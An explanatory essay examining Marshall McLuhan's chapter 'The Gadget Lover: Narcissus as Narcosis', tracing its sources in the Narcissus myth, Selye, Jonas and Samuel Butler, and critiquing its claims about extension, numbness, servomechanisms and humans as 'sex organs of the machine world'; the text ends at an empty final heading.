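# Marshall McLuhan on Extension as Amputation: "The Gadget Lover: Narcissus as Narcosis"

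## The chapter, the Narcissus myth and the medical theory behind it

"The Gadget Lover: Narcissus as Narcosis" is the fourth chapter of *Understanding Media* (1964), the best-known book by the Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980). McLuhan argues that every technology extends some part or function of the human body or mind, and that each extension is also a kind of self-amputation. In his view, the extension numbs people, so they do not notice what the technology is doing to them. They become "servomechanisms" of their tools and, "as it were, the sex organs of the machine world". People now cite the chapter in arguments about dependence on AI and the loss of skills.

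McLuhan uses "amputation" mostly to describe how an overloaded nervous system gets relief by cutting off part of itself, and how that relief comes with a loss of awareness. His sources, a Greek myth and a piece of speculative medicine, show this emphasis fairly clearly. Many later readers instead adopt what can be called the atrophy reading. They take him to be expressing a different, though reasonable, worry that an ability withers once a tool does the work, as a driver who always follows a navigation app may never learn the roads.

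McLuhan came to technology from literature. He was born in Edmonton, studied English at Cambridge and taught at the University of Toronto. *McLuhan's Unconscious* (Rae, 2008) traces his thinking to Catholic theology, the Renaissance and the modernist poets. *Understanding Media* began as a report on new media that he finished in 1960 for the US National Association of Educational Broadcasters, which he thanks in the book's front matter. The published book made him internationally famous but exasperated many reviewers, one of whom called his writing "vague, repetitious, formless". McLuhan said, "I don't explain – I explore", which is a good reason not to read him as a systematic theorist. But he opens three sentences of this chapter with the word "Physiologically", so it is fair to check his physiology.

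### What counts as a medium

McLuhan used "medium" to mean far more than newspapers and television. In the book's opening chapter, he describes a medium as "any extension of ourselves" and, later in the same sentence, as "any new technology" (the passage is reprinted in *Core Definitions 1*, an MIT course handout). The book has separate chapters on speech, roads, number, clothing, housing, money and clocks, as well as print and comics.

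An extension is a part or function of a person continued in another material. Clothing and housing extend the skin, and the wheel extends the foot. McLuhan thought that with electric technology people had gone further and put a working model of the central nervous system outside themselves. He expected a last stage in which machines would simulate consciousness. His extensions range from the first spoken word to the computer, which he names in the chapter.

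Such a broad definition makes the thesis bold and hard to test. If speech counts as a technology, no human group has ever lived without extensions, so there is no un-numbed group to use for comparison.

### Narcissus at the pool

In McLuhan's telling, Narcissus mistakes his reflection in the water for another person, and this extension of himself dulls his perception. The nymph Echo tries to win him with fragments of his own speech but fails, because he has adapted to the image and become "a closed system", responding only to his own extension. McLuhan rejects the usual interpretation that Narcissus fell in love with himself. Narcissus did not know the image was his, and would "obviously" have felt very differently if he had. McLuhan says our culture has long misread the myth because it is so technological and therefore "narcotic". This argument gives readers reason to be wary, since it treats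 disagreement with his thesis as evidence for it.

McLuhan had told the story two years earlier in *Prospect* (1962), published in the magazine *Arts Canada*. In that version, Narcissus falls for an "outering" of himself, and people in cars or in front of televisions do much the same with their gadgets. McLuhan wrote that it matters to know that the thing out there is a bit of yourself, "because otherwise you are never going to get off the hook."

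The myth illustrates numbness well but hardly illustrates atrophy. Narcissus does not recognize his own reflection, but he loses no skill, and the pool does no work for him.

McLuhan's first piece of support is the name Narcissus, which he says is "from the Greek word *narcosis*, or numbness". Liddell and Scott's Greek lexicon, reproduced in the entry *νάρκισσος* on the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy's (BBAW) dictionary portal, credits this ancient connection to Plutarch, who was explaining the flower's name by its narcotic properties, not the boy's name. Brewer's Victorian reference work, *Dictionary of Phrase and Fable*, repeats the connection, so McLuhan could have found it in many places.

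Modern etymologists do not accept the derivation. Robert Beekes, whose view Wiktionary's *νάρκισσος* summarises, judged from the word's ending that it is Pre-Greek, meaning that Greek speakers borrowed it from earlier inhabitants of the region. He attributed the link with *nárkē*, numbness, to folk etymology. The 2020 edition of Bailly's Greek–French dictionary also gives a Pre-Greek origin. De Decker (2016), in *Etymological and Methodological Observations on the ‹PG› and ‹PG?› Vocabulary*, objects to Beekes's assumption that most of the borrowings came from a single lost language, but agrees that Greeks settling among unfamiliar plants would have borrowed many of their local names. It seems, then, that some Greeks associated the name with numbness, but that it does not come from *nárkē*. McLuhan's argument does not depend on the derivation.

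The most famous ancient version of the story, in book 3 of Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, fits McLuhan's reading less well. Baylor University's *Tiresias and Narcissus in Ovid* gives it in A. S. Kline's translation. It starts much as McLuhan has it, with Narcissus mistaking a reflection for a body and pleading with it to come out of the water. But then he notices that the image returns his smiles, tears and nods, and that its lips move without any sound reaching him. "I am he," he says. "I sense it and I am not deceived by my own image." He still goes back to the pool, wastes away beside it, and after death keeps gazing at himself in the waters of the Styx. The seer Tiresias had foretold that the child would live to old age "if he does not discover himself".

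This undermines the central point of McLuhan's reading. He took it as obvious that knowledge would have changed how Narcissus felt, and in 1962 he had presented knowledge as the way to break free. Ovid's Narcissus learns that the reflection is his own, but he still cannot leave it, and he dies. Ovid's version could also support an argument about technology, but a different one: that people understand quite well what a device is doing to them and still cannot leave it alone.

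Ovid's text only partly supports McLuhan's reading. McLuhan treats Echo's failure to win Narcissus as a sign that the image had numbed him, but in Ovid he rejects her out of pride before he has ever seen the pool. He also feels pain after he sees his reflection, weeping, beating his chest and complaining of burning. But he hangs over the water as motionless as a marble statue, and neither food nor rest can draw him away, which fits reasonably well with McLuhan's idea that he is numb to everything else.

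In McLuhan's defence, he never mentions Ovid. He speaks of a Greek myth and a Greek mythmaker, and the story circulated in other forms. In Brewer's summary, for example, Narcissus believes that he is looking at the nymph of the fountain, jumps in after her and dies without finding out. Brewer wrongly cites Ovid for this version. A writer may choose the version that suits him, but he cannot then use the myth as independent evidence of "a fact of human experience", because the most famous version, Ovid's, contradicts it. The myth illustrates the idea of numbness, but the evidence for that idea has to come from somewhere else, and McLuhan looked for it in medicine.

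### Selye and Jonas

McLuhan writes that "medical researchers like Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas" hold that all extensions of ourselves are attempts to maintain equilibrium, and that they regard any such extension as "autoamputation". He groups together two men with very different claims to authority, and the term "autoamputation" comes from only one of them.

Selye (1907–1982), who was born in Vienna and spent most of his career in Montreal, founded the modern study of stress with a 74-line note to *Nature* in 1936 (Rochette, Dogon and Vergely, *Stress*, 2023). Rats he exposed to harms as different as cold, drugs and injury all developed the same signs, which *Stress, allostasis and organ failure* (2026) lists as enlarged adrenal glands, a shrunken thymus and stomach ulcers. Selye called this pattern the general adaptation syndrome and divided it into stages of alarm, resistance and exhaustion.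 He later defined stress as the "nonspecific response of the body to any demand made on ...".

The useful part of Selye's theory for McLuhan is that the stress response is nonspecific. If the body responds to every kind of strain in the same general way, a war, a loud noise and a new invention can seem comparable. *Adult hippocampal neurogenesis shapes adaptation and improves stress response* (2021), a review, reports that researchers still regard non-specificity as one of the field's crucial ideas, but it also notes that Selye's 1936 paper dealt only with physical agents, not psychological or social ones. The strains McLuhan describes are largely social, such as a faster pace of life, heavier loads and more trade. *Stress entropic load* (2018) identifies a further weakness, that Selye ignored how differently individuals perceive the same stressor, which is a problem for anyone using his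 theory to explain what technology does to everybody.

McLuhan had known Selye's work for a decade. Selye's article "Stress" ran in 1953 in the first issue of *Explorations*, the Toronto journal of McLuhan and the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter, according to the Explorations Project's *Footnotes*. A note with the same title, apparently by McLuhan, followed in the eighth issue in 1957. The passage quoted in *Verbi-Voco-Visual note on the chemistry of experience*, on the site McLuhan's New Sciences, has little to do with amputation. It takes up Selye's suggestion that all vital phenomena come down to differences in how strongly certain basic "targets" in the body are activated.

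McLuhan took the idea of amputation from Jonas, a physician whose *Irritation and Counterirritation* appeared in 1962. The broadcasters' report dates from 1960, so McLuhan must have added this part of the argument while turning the report into a book.

Jonas started from counter-irritation, an old and respectable practice. James Ross, a Manchester doctor, defined it in *Selected Abstracts* in 1874 as applying an irritant to one part of the body to influence a disease process nearby. A blister, for instance, might ease the pain of pleurisy. Gammon and Starr later studied the effect in experiments, causing pain in the forearm with an irritant ointment or an injection of salt solution. They applied cold, hot water or electric shocks as the counter-irritant and charted how the pain rose and fell over the following seconds. In all these cases, someone applies the second stimulus on purpose, and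 it relieves a local pain.

Jonas made the much broader claim that the nervous system protects itself in a similar way, without anyone deciding that it should. According to the extracts in *Jonas on 'Jimmy'*, also on McLuhan's New Sciences, people live in "a sea of stimuli" and shut much of it out. When there is too much to shut out, the brain "will set into motion an amputative process" in which the senses let in less and the muscles around the skull tighten against blows from outside. Jonas explained the severe headaches of one patient, Jimmy, in this way. Jimmy was an irritable man who never took time off and swallowed five to ten aspirins a day, and repeated check-ups had found nothing. Jonas saw the headache as the visible sign of a brain trying to eliminate itself, "a form of biological suicide". McLuhan's description of electric technology as "a desperate and suicidal autoamputation"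 clearly draws on this idea.

The idea that modern life overwhelms the nerves long predated Jonas. Buck-Morss notes in *Aesthetics and Anaesthetics, Part II* that doctors had been diagnosing "neurasthenia", described in terms of shattered nerves and breakdowns, since 1869. Jonas contributed the mechanism, which McLuhan adopted almost word for word.

The clearest case is a fall. Jonas asks his readers to imagine someone who opens a faulty lift door, steps forward expecting the lift, and drops six feet to the bottom of the shaft, landing unhurt. McLuhan has "a person who drops a few feet unexpectedly". Cameron McEwen pointed out the match in *McLuhan's health 1957-1967*, on the same site, and it goes well beyond the general idea:

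| Stage of the fall | Jonas, 1962 | McLuhan, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| First effect | "an increased threshold to all types of perception" | "an increased threshold to all types of perception" |
| Name for it | "a generalized numbness" | "a generalized numbness" |
| Pain | "unaware of pain or sensory stimuli" | "immunity to all pain or sensory stimuli" |
| Delayed reaction | what would have happened "if the CNS had been properly prepared" | what would have happened "if the central nervous system had been prepared in advance" |
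| Outward signs | sweating, trembling, nausea, dizziness | trembling and sweating |

McLuhan names Jonas earlier in the chapter but not at this point, and he puts none of the shared wording in quotation marks. He adds bereavement to the example of the fall and calls both "extreme instances of amputations of the self", although the man in Jonas's example loses only sensation, and only for a while. McLuhan also leaves out a detail that would have helped his argument. Jonas's dazed man can find his way around obstacles but cannot recognise familiar objects, much like McLuhan's Narcissus, who can see his reflection but does not recognise it.

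Jonas was modest about his medical theory. The subtitle of *Irritation and counterirritation*, as given in HathiTrust's library record, calls it "a hypothesis about the autoamputative property of the nervous system" and "a scientific excursion into theoretical medicine". McLuhan describes it as something medical researchers "hold" and "find", but he reports no experiment that would justify presenting the hypothesis as a finding. He concedes that neither Selye nor Jonas set out to explain invention or technology. The step from a nervous system that dulls its own senses to a species that builds wheels and computers is therefore McLuhan's own, and Selye's reputation is not evidence for it.

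McLuhan may have had other influences. Rae argues that his habit of treating pain or trauma as the cause of unconscious change owes an unacknowledged debt to Freud. This is plausible for his general outlook, but his wording about the fall points to Jonas. McEwen interprets McLuhan's writing about shock and numbness as also describing his own blackouts and the stroke that nearly killed him in 1960.

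Jonas's example also counts against the atrophy reading, because the numbness of the man in the lift shaft wears off, and an ability that has withered from disuse does not come back like that. He keeps the use of his legs, and the numbness temporarily protects him from a flood of sensation he could not otherwise bear. When it lifts, he begins to shake. McLuhan kept this recovery in his own version, where the victim "only gradually" regains normal sensitivity to sights and sounds.

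## How an extension amputates and numbs

The argument starts from balance. McLuhan, in *The Gadget Lover*, treats the central nervous system as the part of a person that the rest of the body exists to protect, and he explains invention as one of the ways it protects itself. Put in order, his steps are these:

1. The central nervous system seeks equilibrium. The other organs act as buffers against sudden changes in the physical and social surroundings.
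2. When a stimulus is too strong, and the person can neither locate its cause nor avoid it, the nervous system isolates or cuts off the organ, sense or function under strain.
3. Invention works in the same way. A faster pace or a heavier load strains some function, and people move that function into a material outside the body.
4. Outside the body the function works on its own, and at much greater intensity.
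5. The nervous system can bear this intensity "only through numbness or blocking of perception".
6. Numbed users do not recognise the extension as their own. In McLuhan's words, "Self-amputation forbids self-recognition."
7. The other senses rebalance automatically, which he calls closure.

McLuhan's argument is weakest where it moves from reflex to invention. The nervous system dulls pain involuntarily and within one body. Inventing is usually deliberate, and the inventor is often not the person under strain. McLuhan connects the two by treating a society as if it had nerves, with "group pressures and irritations" that prompt inventions as counter-irritants.

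McLuhan links intensity with numbness through the example of a dental device called the audiac. The patient wears headphones and turns up the noise until the drill no longer hurts. McLuhan infers that any technology that singles out one sense for intense use will numb people in a similar way. But the patient still hears the noise and has lost only the pain. He also knows what the headphones are for and controls the volume himself. One sensation is masking another here, but McLuhan needs an example of a user who is unaware of what a device is doing to him.

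McLuhan bases his idea of closure on a comparison between sensation and colour. A colour is always 100 per cent colour, however much its components vary, and he thinks the total of sensation is fixed in the same way. If the total is fixed, a gain for one sense must change the shares of the others. When film-makers added sound to silent pictures, for instance, mime and touch came to matter less. McLuhan doesn't measure the total or anyone's shares, but the comparison explains why he thinks nobody can use a technology without being affected by it. In his view, people who listen to the radio have already accepted a new balance among their senses.

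### The wheel

McLuhan uses the wheel as an example. Writing and money speed up exchange, so people have more to carry, which strains their feet. They relieve the strain by handing the work over to the wheel. McLuhan calls this transfer the extension or "amputation" of the function from the body. The wheel does one thing that feet do, moving a load forward, with far more power. People can bear this new intensity only by not perceiving it, and they fail to see that the wheel is an extension of their own feet.

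Much later in *Understanding Media*, in a chapter on the wheel, the bicycle and the aeroplane, McLuhan describes what people fail to notice. Wheels need roads, and roads bring produce from the fields faster. The towns at the end of those roads grow larger, more specialised and more aggressive, and the wheeled vehicle appears at once as a war chariot. McLuhan calls the wheel "an ablative absolute of feet" and says that such things "alter the syntax of society". The first phrase is a pun on ablation, the surgical removal of a body part, and on the ablative absolute, a Latin phrase that stands grammatically apart from the rest of its sentence.

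The relief does not last. Each invention brings new strains, which prompt more inventions. McLuhan compares the counter-irritant to a drug habit because it usually does more harm than the strain it was meant to relieve.

One obvious problem with treating the wheel as an extension of the foot is that feet do not rotate. Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, thought people got the idea of the wheel by noticing that a log is easier to roll than to shove. If he was right, they copied something they saw rather than extending a part of the body. McLuhan quotes Mumford's remark but only asserts the point in dispute, that under stress it is "more natural" to let part of our own body go into another material than to copy the motion of an outside object. His account of the cause also changes in the later chapter, where writing and money are no longer part of the explanation. There, settled farming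 and local specialisation create the need for transport, and people meet it with porters, pack animals and sledges before they have wheels.

### The nervous system outside the body

Electric technology does not fit the pattern of earlier cases such as the wheel, in which the nervous system protects itself by giving up something less important. With electric media, McLuhan says, people have set outside themselves "a live model of the central nervous system itself", so they have cut off what the amputation was supposed to protect. He suggests that mechanising one organ after another since the invention of printing made social life too violent for the nerves to endure. He is tentative ("it could well be"), with reason, because he does not explain what remains inside the body to benefit from the relief.

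McLuhan is much less tentative about the result. He writes that we must numb our exposed nervous system "or we will die". He uses this numbness to explain both the apathy of the electric age and a new kind of insight. When the nerves are numb, he argues, conscious awareness passes to "the physical life of man", and people can see for the first time that technology extends the body. He gives no way of telling whether numbness will lead to blindness or understanding.

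### Three meanings of amputation

McLuhan uses "amputation" for both the cause of invention and its effect, and later readers have added a meaning of their own.

| Meaning | In the case of the wheel | McLuhan's position in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from strain | Overburdened people stop carrying loads on foot | He asserts it, as the cause of invention |
| Loss of awareness | People do not see what wheels are doing to them and their towns | He asserts it, as the effect of invention |
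| Decay of the unaided ability | People who always ride can no longer walk far | He does not assert it |

McLuhan describes self-amputation as "an immediate relief of strain" and applies it to every medium "from speech to computer". He states the loss of awareness just as directly. But he never says that using carts weakens people's legs, and everything he says about the wheel could be true of someone who rides to work every day and runs marathons at weekends.

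McLuhan comes closer to the atrophy reading in other places. Elsewhere in *Understanding Media*, he writes that the alphabet "diminishes the role of the other senses" and that practical Westerners "long ago eroded or suppressed" their more complex feelings. In his 1969 *Playboy* interview, he blamed the alphabet for an "atrophy of the unconscious" and said that literate people had let much of their emotional life wither.

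In these passages, though, a technology weakens faculties other than the one it extends. The alphabet extends sight, which becomes dominant while hearing, touch and feeling lose ground. On the atrophy reading, the loss would instead be in the ability that the tool takes over. McLuhan is describing closure over many centuries, and he thinks people can recover at least some of what they have lost, since he says radio reawakened the "tribal memories" of literate people.

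McLuhan gives the atrophy reading some support in two other passages, but not in the chapter that people usually cite for it. Drawing on the philosopher Henri Bergson, he says that speech, which extends consciousness, also diminishes people's "intuitive awareness". He also warns that when creatures have adapted perfectly to one environment, even a slight change can leave them "without any resource to meet new challenge". This warning is close to the modern worry about deskilling, although he is discussing narrow specialists, not people whose tools do their work for them.

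### Altered sources and unlike extensions

McLuhan first set out his idea of extension in 1962, relying on the anthropologist Edward T. Hall and the biologist J. Z. Young. Lachance (1996), in *Proxemics and Prosthetics*, reread both writers and found that McLuhan had changed what they said.

Young made what he called a "speculative suggestion" that a stimulus breaks up a pattern of united activity in the brain, which then tries one sequence of actions after another until the pattern returns. He wrote only that we "tend to" fit ourselves to the world, and he said he could not develop the idea in detail. McLuhan turned this into an "inevitable drive" for closure whenever people extend or suppress a sense. He also left out Young's point about learning, which is that the search forms new connections in the brain. Lachance says that McLuhan introduced the word "completion", which is a little unfair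 because the word appears in Young's passage. McLuhan also printed that passage with its hedges intact, so his readers could see the difference.

Hall was interested in activities that people once did with their bodies and now do with tools, as when transport networks replace feet and backs. McLuhan narrowed this to the extension of sense organs and added that each extension disturbs all the other senses. He did not quote the passage in which Hall describes people who moved as though their skis "were an actual extension of the foot".

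Skiing is an awkward case for McLuhan because skis become an extension of the foot through skill, and nobody learns to ski without paying attention to what the skis are doing. Lachance thinks this would "cripple" the claim that extensions change people without their knowledge. It is a good counterexample to the idea that extensions automatically numb people. But McLuhan could still make the weaker claim that people overlook an extension's wider effects, since a skier may feel every change in the snow and never think about how skiing has changed the village where he spends his holidays.

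Lachance summarises the objections of another critic, Donald Theall, who complained that McLuhan fails to separate primary extensions such as housing from secondary or tertiary ones such as print. The difference matters for the argument about strain. A house takes over part of the body's work of keeping warm, but print multiplies writing, which records speech, so it is much harder to say which overloaded organ people were relieving when they began to print. Theall also found no proper connection between extension, which is a motor activity, and closure, which happens in the brain. Lachance notes that the contraceptive pill is an even stranger case, because people swallow it and it extends no organ. McLuhan nevertheless counted it as a technology and said it would turn people into "precise machines".

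### A law for every tool

McLuhan applies his law to every tool, so some possible observation should count against it. It is hard to think of one he would have accepted, and Lachance calls the model "overdetermined and foreclosed". According to McLuhan, television sharpened the visual sense in Europe but awakened hearing and touch in America, because the two cultures started with different balances of the senses. This explanation would be fair if he could measure those balances beforehand, but he had no way to do so.

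Wilbur Schramm had compared children in places with and without television, the kind of comparison that could test McLuhan's claim. McLuhan approved of the comparison but dismissed the findings because Schramm had recorded programme preferences, viewing time and vocabulary. His complaint is reasonable, since none of these measures perception, but he offered no measurements of his own.

Spectacles fit McLuhan's idea of relief, because they ease strained eyes, but they fit his idea of numbness badly. People take their glasses off at night and notice at once what difference the lenses make. They may forget the frames on their nose, but that is ordinary habituation. McLuhan says that glasses "intensify the outward-going vision", yet most wearers only want to bring weak sight up to normal, so their nerves have no overwhelming new intensity to block out.

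McLuhan was more interested in how glasses affect the onlooker. In 1964 he treated them as "hot", meaning that they fill in a woman's image and leave little for others to complete, and he cited the saying that men seldom make passes at girls who wear glasses. In 1969 he told Playboy that a girl in glasses is "inherently cool" and that this is why boys do make passes at her, without mentioning that he had changed his mind. He said in the same interview that he was ready to "junk any statement" that events failed to bear out, but here he kept the principle and used it to explain the opposite behavior.

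### Extension without amputation

One can accept McLuhan's idea that technology extends people without accepting that it injures them. Brey (2000), in *Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, examined McLuhan's theory alongside those of Ernst Kapp and David Rothenberg. In Brey's account, people start with only their bodies and minds as means of carrying out their intentions, and artefacts add to those means. This doesn't require a wheel to copy a foot or a compass to correspond to any organ. Adding one means also does not automatically remove another. Someone who buys a bicycle can still walk, and studying cyclists could show whether they walk less well after ten years. Clive Lawson, a Cambridge scholar, similarly argues that technology extends human capabilities, an idea he distinguishes from the more direct extension of faculties in Kapp and McLuhan.

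McLuhan also writes as if "man" were a single person who strains, invents and goes numb. In *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, Pieper (2024) asks whether technology is a strategy of humans in relation to nature or of some humans over others. The distinction matters in one of McLuhan's own examples, in which missionaries in Australia gave steel axes to Aboriginal women and children. The stone axe had been scarce and a mark of male importance, and the men's standing collapsed when they had to borrow the new axes from the women. The people whose lives the axes upset had not invented them to relieve a strain of their own.

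McLuhan may never have meant "amputation" literally. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, concluded in 2026 that the extension argument is "a nice metaphor" that people should not take literally. This is probably the most charitable reading of the chapter, but it weakens the argument, because a metaphor can help readers notice numbness where it exists without establishing that every tool must produce it.

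### How McLuhan could notice

If every extension numbs its users, McLuhan should have been numb too, since he read print and lived with radio and television like everyone else.

McLuhan's first answer was to allow exceptions to the numbing. In *Understanding Media* he says the serious artist can encounter technology "with impunity" because the artist is an expert on changes in perception. He also thinks that when two media meet, people can see the form of each, which can "snap us out of the Narcissus-narcosis".

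In a 1969 Playboy interview, McLuhan gave a fuller account. He said that when people extend an organ or a sense, the nervous system "appears to institute a self-protective numbing of the affected area". They remain as unaware of the effects as a fish is of water, and they see an environment fully only after a new one has replaced it. The interviewer asked why anyone should try to dispel the numbness if it protects people from pain. McLuhan replied that earlier media had spread slowly enough for people to absorb the shock. Electric media were transforming everything almost at once, so survival now depended on understanding them, which he said would give people "a measure of control". He added that the same speed made the pattern visible, and that ordinary people were beginning to perceive what only artists had perceived before.

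This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the physiology. Artists have the same kind of nervous system as everyone else. If people must go numb or die, an artist who stays alert should be in serious danger, and McLuhan does not say what protects him. His point about speed is also puzzling, because in his own example of a fall, the person goes numb because the drop is sudden. By that reasoning, the electric age should be the most numb. Yet McLuhan told the magazine that young people raised on television "cannot take refuge" in the trance that protects their elders, which makes a whole generation an exception.

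McLuhan (1962) had put the claim more cautiously in *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, where he wrote that every technology "has the power to numb human awareness" while people are first absorbing it. That version allows that some people may escape the numbness and that it may wear off.

In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan also explains unawareness without appealing to physiology. He compares the content of a medium to the meat that a burglar brings "to distract the watchdog of the mind". People argue about television programmes and overlook how the set has changed their evenings. His example is the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff, who had said that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that everything depends on how people use them. McLuhan called this "the voice of the current somnambulism". On McLuhan's own account, Sarnoff was attending to the wrong thing, which is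 a mistake people can correct. Nothing in the story suggests that his nerves were overloaded.

People who aren't artists can also notice what an extension changes. McLuhan reports that UNESCO installed running water in some villages in India, and that the villagers soon asked for the pipes to be removed because their social life had suffered once nobody needed to go to the communal well. They knew what the pipes had changed because they remembered life without them. Lachance finds a similar point in the biologist Hans Hass, another of McLuhan's sources, who observed that people may possess their "artificial organs" only temporarily and so can compare life with and without them. This comparison is easy with glasses and still possible with water pipes, but nobody can give up speech for a week to see its effects.

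## Users as servomechanisms and as the sex organs of the machine world

McLuhan thought that people who do not notice how a tool affects them end up serving it. He called such a user a "servomechanism", an engineering term for a device that keeps correcting itself to follow a signal.

A ship's powered steering is a servomechanism. The helmsman chooses a target angle for the rudder, and a motor does all the correcting. Suppose the target is 20 degrees and a sensor shows that the rudder is at 12. The error is the target minus the measured position, here 8 degrees. The motor turns the rudder to reduce the error, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats until almost no error remains.

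In McLuhan's use of "servomechanism", the person takes the place of the motor and keeps adjusting to meet a target set by the tool. His examples are a paddler and his canoe, a cowboy and his horse, and an executive and his clock.

### The executive and his clock

McLuhan does not explain his examples, but the one about the clock is easy to work out. An executive has a meeting at nine. At ten to nine he is still on the telephone at the wrong end of the building, so when he notices the time he cuts the call short. He walks quickly, checks the time again in the corridor and slows down a little. He has measured an error and corrected it by adjusting to the clock, which has not adjusted to him.

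The executive, though, is keeping an agreement with other people. He and his colleagues settled on nine o'clock, and he can call them to ask for half past, whereas a rudder motor has no way to negotiate the angle the helmsman sets. McLuhan could reply that people can hold each other to nine sharp only because they own clocks. That is a fair point about how a tool changes what people expect of one another, but it is far from showing that the clock controls the executive.

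His other examples fit less well. A paddler constantly corrects the canoe's course, but he has decided where to land. A horse responds to the rein, so it does much of the following itself. Even Narcissus, whom McLuhan describes as the servomechanism of his own image, is an odd case, because a reflection copies the person in front of it. He may hold still to keep the image in view, but he initiates its movements.

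The comparison of users to servomechanisms does not support reading amputation as atrophy. A servomechanism that can no longer follow its signal is broken, and someone who spends years adjusting to a canoe becomes very good at paddling.

### Tools as gods

McLuhan writes that to use our extensions at all, we must serve them "as gods or minor religions". The comparison comes from a psalm he quotes shortly before, which he numbers 113, as in the Latin Bible (it is 115 in most English Bibles). The psalmist mocks idols of silver and gold, which have mouths but do not speak and eyes but do not see, and warns that "they that make them shall be like unto them".

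The psalm suits McLuhan's argument in two ways. People make an idol and then bow down to it, much as Narcissus is captivated by an image without knowing that it is his. The worshippers also end up with eyes that do not see, which is close to what McLuhan means by numbness. But he connects idols to tools only by adding his own phrase, saying that the psalmist is describing "the beholding of idols, or the use of technology". The psalmist complains that idols are useless, because they have feet and cannot walk. A wheel or a radio is useful, which is why people put up with what using it requires of them.

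McLuhan also cites William Blake's *Jerusalem*, which he reads as explaining why people become what they behold. The lines he quotes are about reason cut off from imagination and about perception closing up, and McLuhan again adds the connection to technology himself.

Without the religious language, the claim is modest. Every tool has requirements that people must meet to get its benefits. A pianist has to put her fingers where the keys are, but doing so isn't a form of worship.

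### The computer and the thermostat

When McLuhan repeated the passage for Playboy in 1969, he replaced the canoe with a kayak. He also added a fourth example, saying that the cyberneticist, "and soon the entire world," is the servomechanism of his computer.

In the same interview he described a much larger feedback loop, in which a computer could direct "a network of global thermostats" to adjust the media that whole populations received. Italy might get five hours less television to encourage newspaper reading during an election, and Venezuela an extra 25 hours to cool the "tribal temperature" that radio had raised. In this scheme the thermostats regulate people, much as an ordinary thermostat regulates the air in a room.

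The interviewer asked how this differed from brainwashing. McLuhan granted that it could be brainwashing "or far worse", but said that what the computers would be programmed to do depended on future societies and was "in our own hands". Somebody therefore has to set the computers' target, and the important question is who. McLuhan's word "servomechanism" makes that question easy to miss because it describes only the person who follows the target.

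### The bee and the machine

In the chapter's most notorious line, McLuhan writes, "Man becomes, as it were, the sex organs of the machine world". He compares people to bees, which enable plants "to fecundate and to evolve ever new forms".

McLuhan compares people who use machines to bees that pollinate plants. A bee visits flowers for nectar and carries pollen between them, so plants that cannot move can cross and produce new varieties. People likewise use machines for their own benefit. They also copy the ones that work and combine features from different machines into new models, which the machines could not do for themselves. In return, McLuhan says, the machine world fulfils man's wishes faster by "providing him with wealth". People can multiply machines without caring about the future of machinery, just as bees can pollinate plants without caring about the future of plants.

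McLuhan's comparison with the bee is anatomically loose, since flowers have their own sex organs and the bee only carries pollen between them. His "as it were" presumably allows for this.

McLuhan returns to the image in the book's chapter on the motorcar, where he writes that men "have always been the sex organs of the technological world". He is mocking market researchers who had discovered that drivers treat the car as a sex object. He thinks the car is no more a sex object than the wheel or the hammer, because people reproduce all three. The word "always" implies that the relationship is as old as tools, so it cannot be a danger peculiar to modern machinery.

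### Butler's clover

McLuhan's comparison of people to bees was about ninety years old when he used it. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machines in *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits an imaginary country and translates a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The treatise's author fears that machines will evolve beyond people and wants to destroy the more advanced ones. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by saying that their lack of a reproductive system is "only apparent".

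Samuel Butler argues that a machine has a reproductive system if it can systematically produce another machine, even if people have to make it do so. Many plants need help from insects to reproduce, and nobody denies that red clover can reproduce just because it needs a bee. "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover," Butler writes, and he asks why people should not be part of the machines' system in the same way.

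He also considers the objection that machines do not produce their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. He answers that a butterfly's egg becomes a caterpillar rather than a butterfly, and that most ants never breed but fetch food for the colony, so certain machines might similarly do the breeding for the rest.

Butler's phrase "part of the reproductive system" is more accurate than McLuhan's "sex organs". As in McLuhan, Butler's machines reward man "liberally" for hastening their development, but the Erewhonian treatise presents this as a trap, because the machines "serve that they may rule". That may not be Butler's own opinion. A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs outside the body, which is very close to McLuhan's idea of extension.

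McLuhan had known the novel for years. In his first book, *The Mechanical Bride* (1951), he credited Butler with seeing that machines evolve new types "with the help of the machine tenders". He added that the tenders were themselves taking on the machine's "rigidity and thoughtless behaviorism". In a 1962 essay, quoted in *Evolution* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2024), he wrote that Butler could argue that evolution had moved from the biological to the mechanical plane.

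McLuhan mentions Butler again in the chapter on the wheel in *Understanding Media*, saying that Butler had at least indicated that machines have "vicarious powers of reproduction". Butler himself uses the word "vicarious" in the same discussion of breeding machines. McLuhan does not name Butler in either passage that compares humans to bees, but the insect, the reproduction and the reward all match Butler's version, so it is hard to believe that McLuhan thought of the comparison independently.

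### Warning or partnership

The line can be read as a warning that people have become subordinate to their machines, or as a description of mutual dependence. McLuhan gave some support to both readings. He told Playboy that people who stay in their trance will be the slaves of the new media. But in the same interview he restated the bee comparison and concluded that "man's relationship with his machinery is thus inherently symbiotic", a "marriage" that had always existed.

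The second reading fits the bee comparison better. A bee gains from visiting flowers, and McLuhan turns next to what people gain. He thought that anyone who used a tool unavoidably served it, but he describes slavery as the result of failing to understand media. His history may explain the mixed tone. He said that he had "loathed machinery" for many years, until he wrote *The Mechanical Bride*. He then "ceased being a moralist and became a student", but some of his old point of view remained in that book. His use of Butler in 1951 is accordingly much gloomier than the bee comparison of 1964.

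Mutual dependence can still leave some of those involved with a poor share of the benefits. Butler's treatise describes an army of colliers, stokers and merchants who keep the steam engines fed, and raises the question of how many people spend their lives tending machines night and day. The stoker did the work that McLuhan compares to a bee's, but the engine's owner got most of the profit. McLuhan again treats "man" as a single person who both does the work and collects the wealth.

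The comparison is also weak because engineers design machines deliberately. They decide what a machine is for, compare designs and scrap the failures. Bees influence flowers, because the plants they prefer leave more seed, but they don't try to improve them. Helping something reproduce also doesn't mean being ruled by it. A gardener who takes cuttings from a rose is part of its reproductive system in Butler's sense, but she can still choose to dig it up.

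### Later bees

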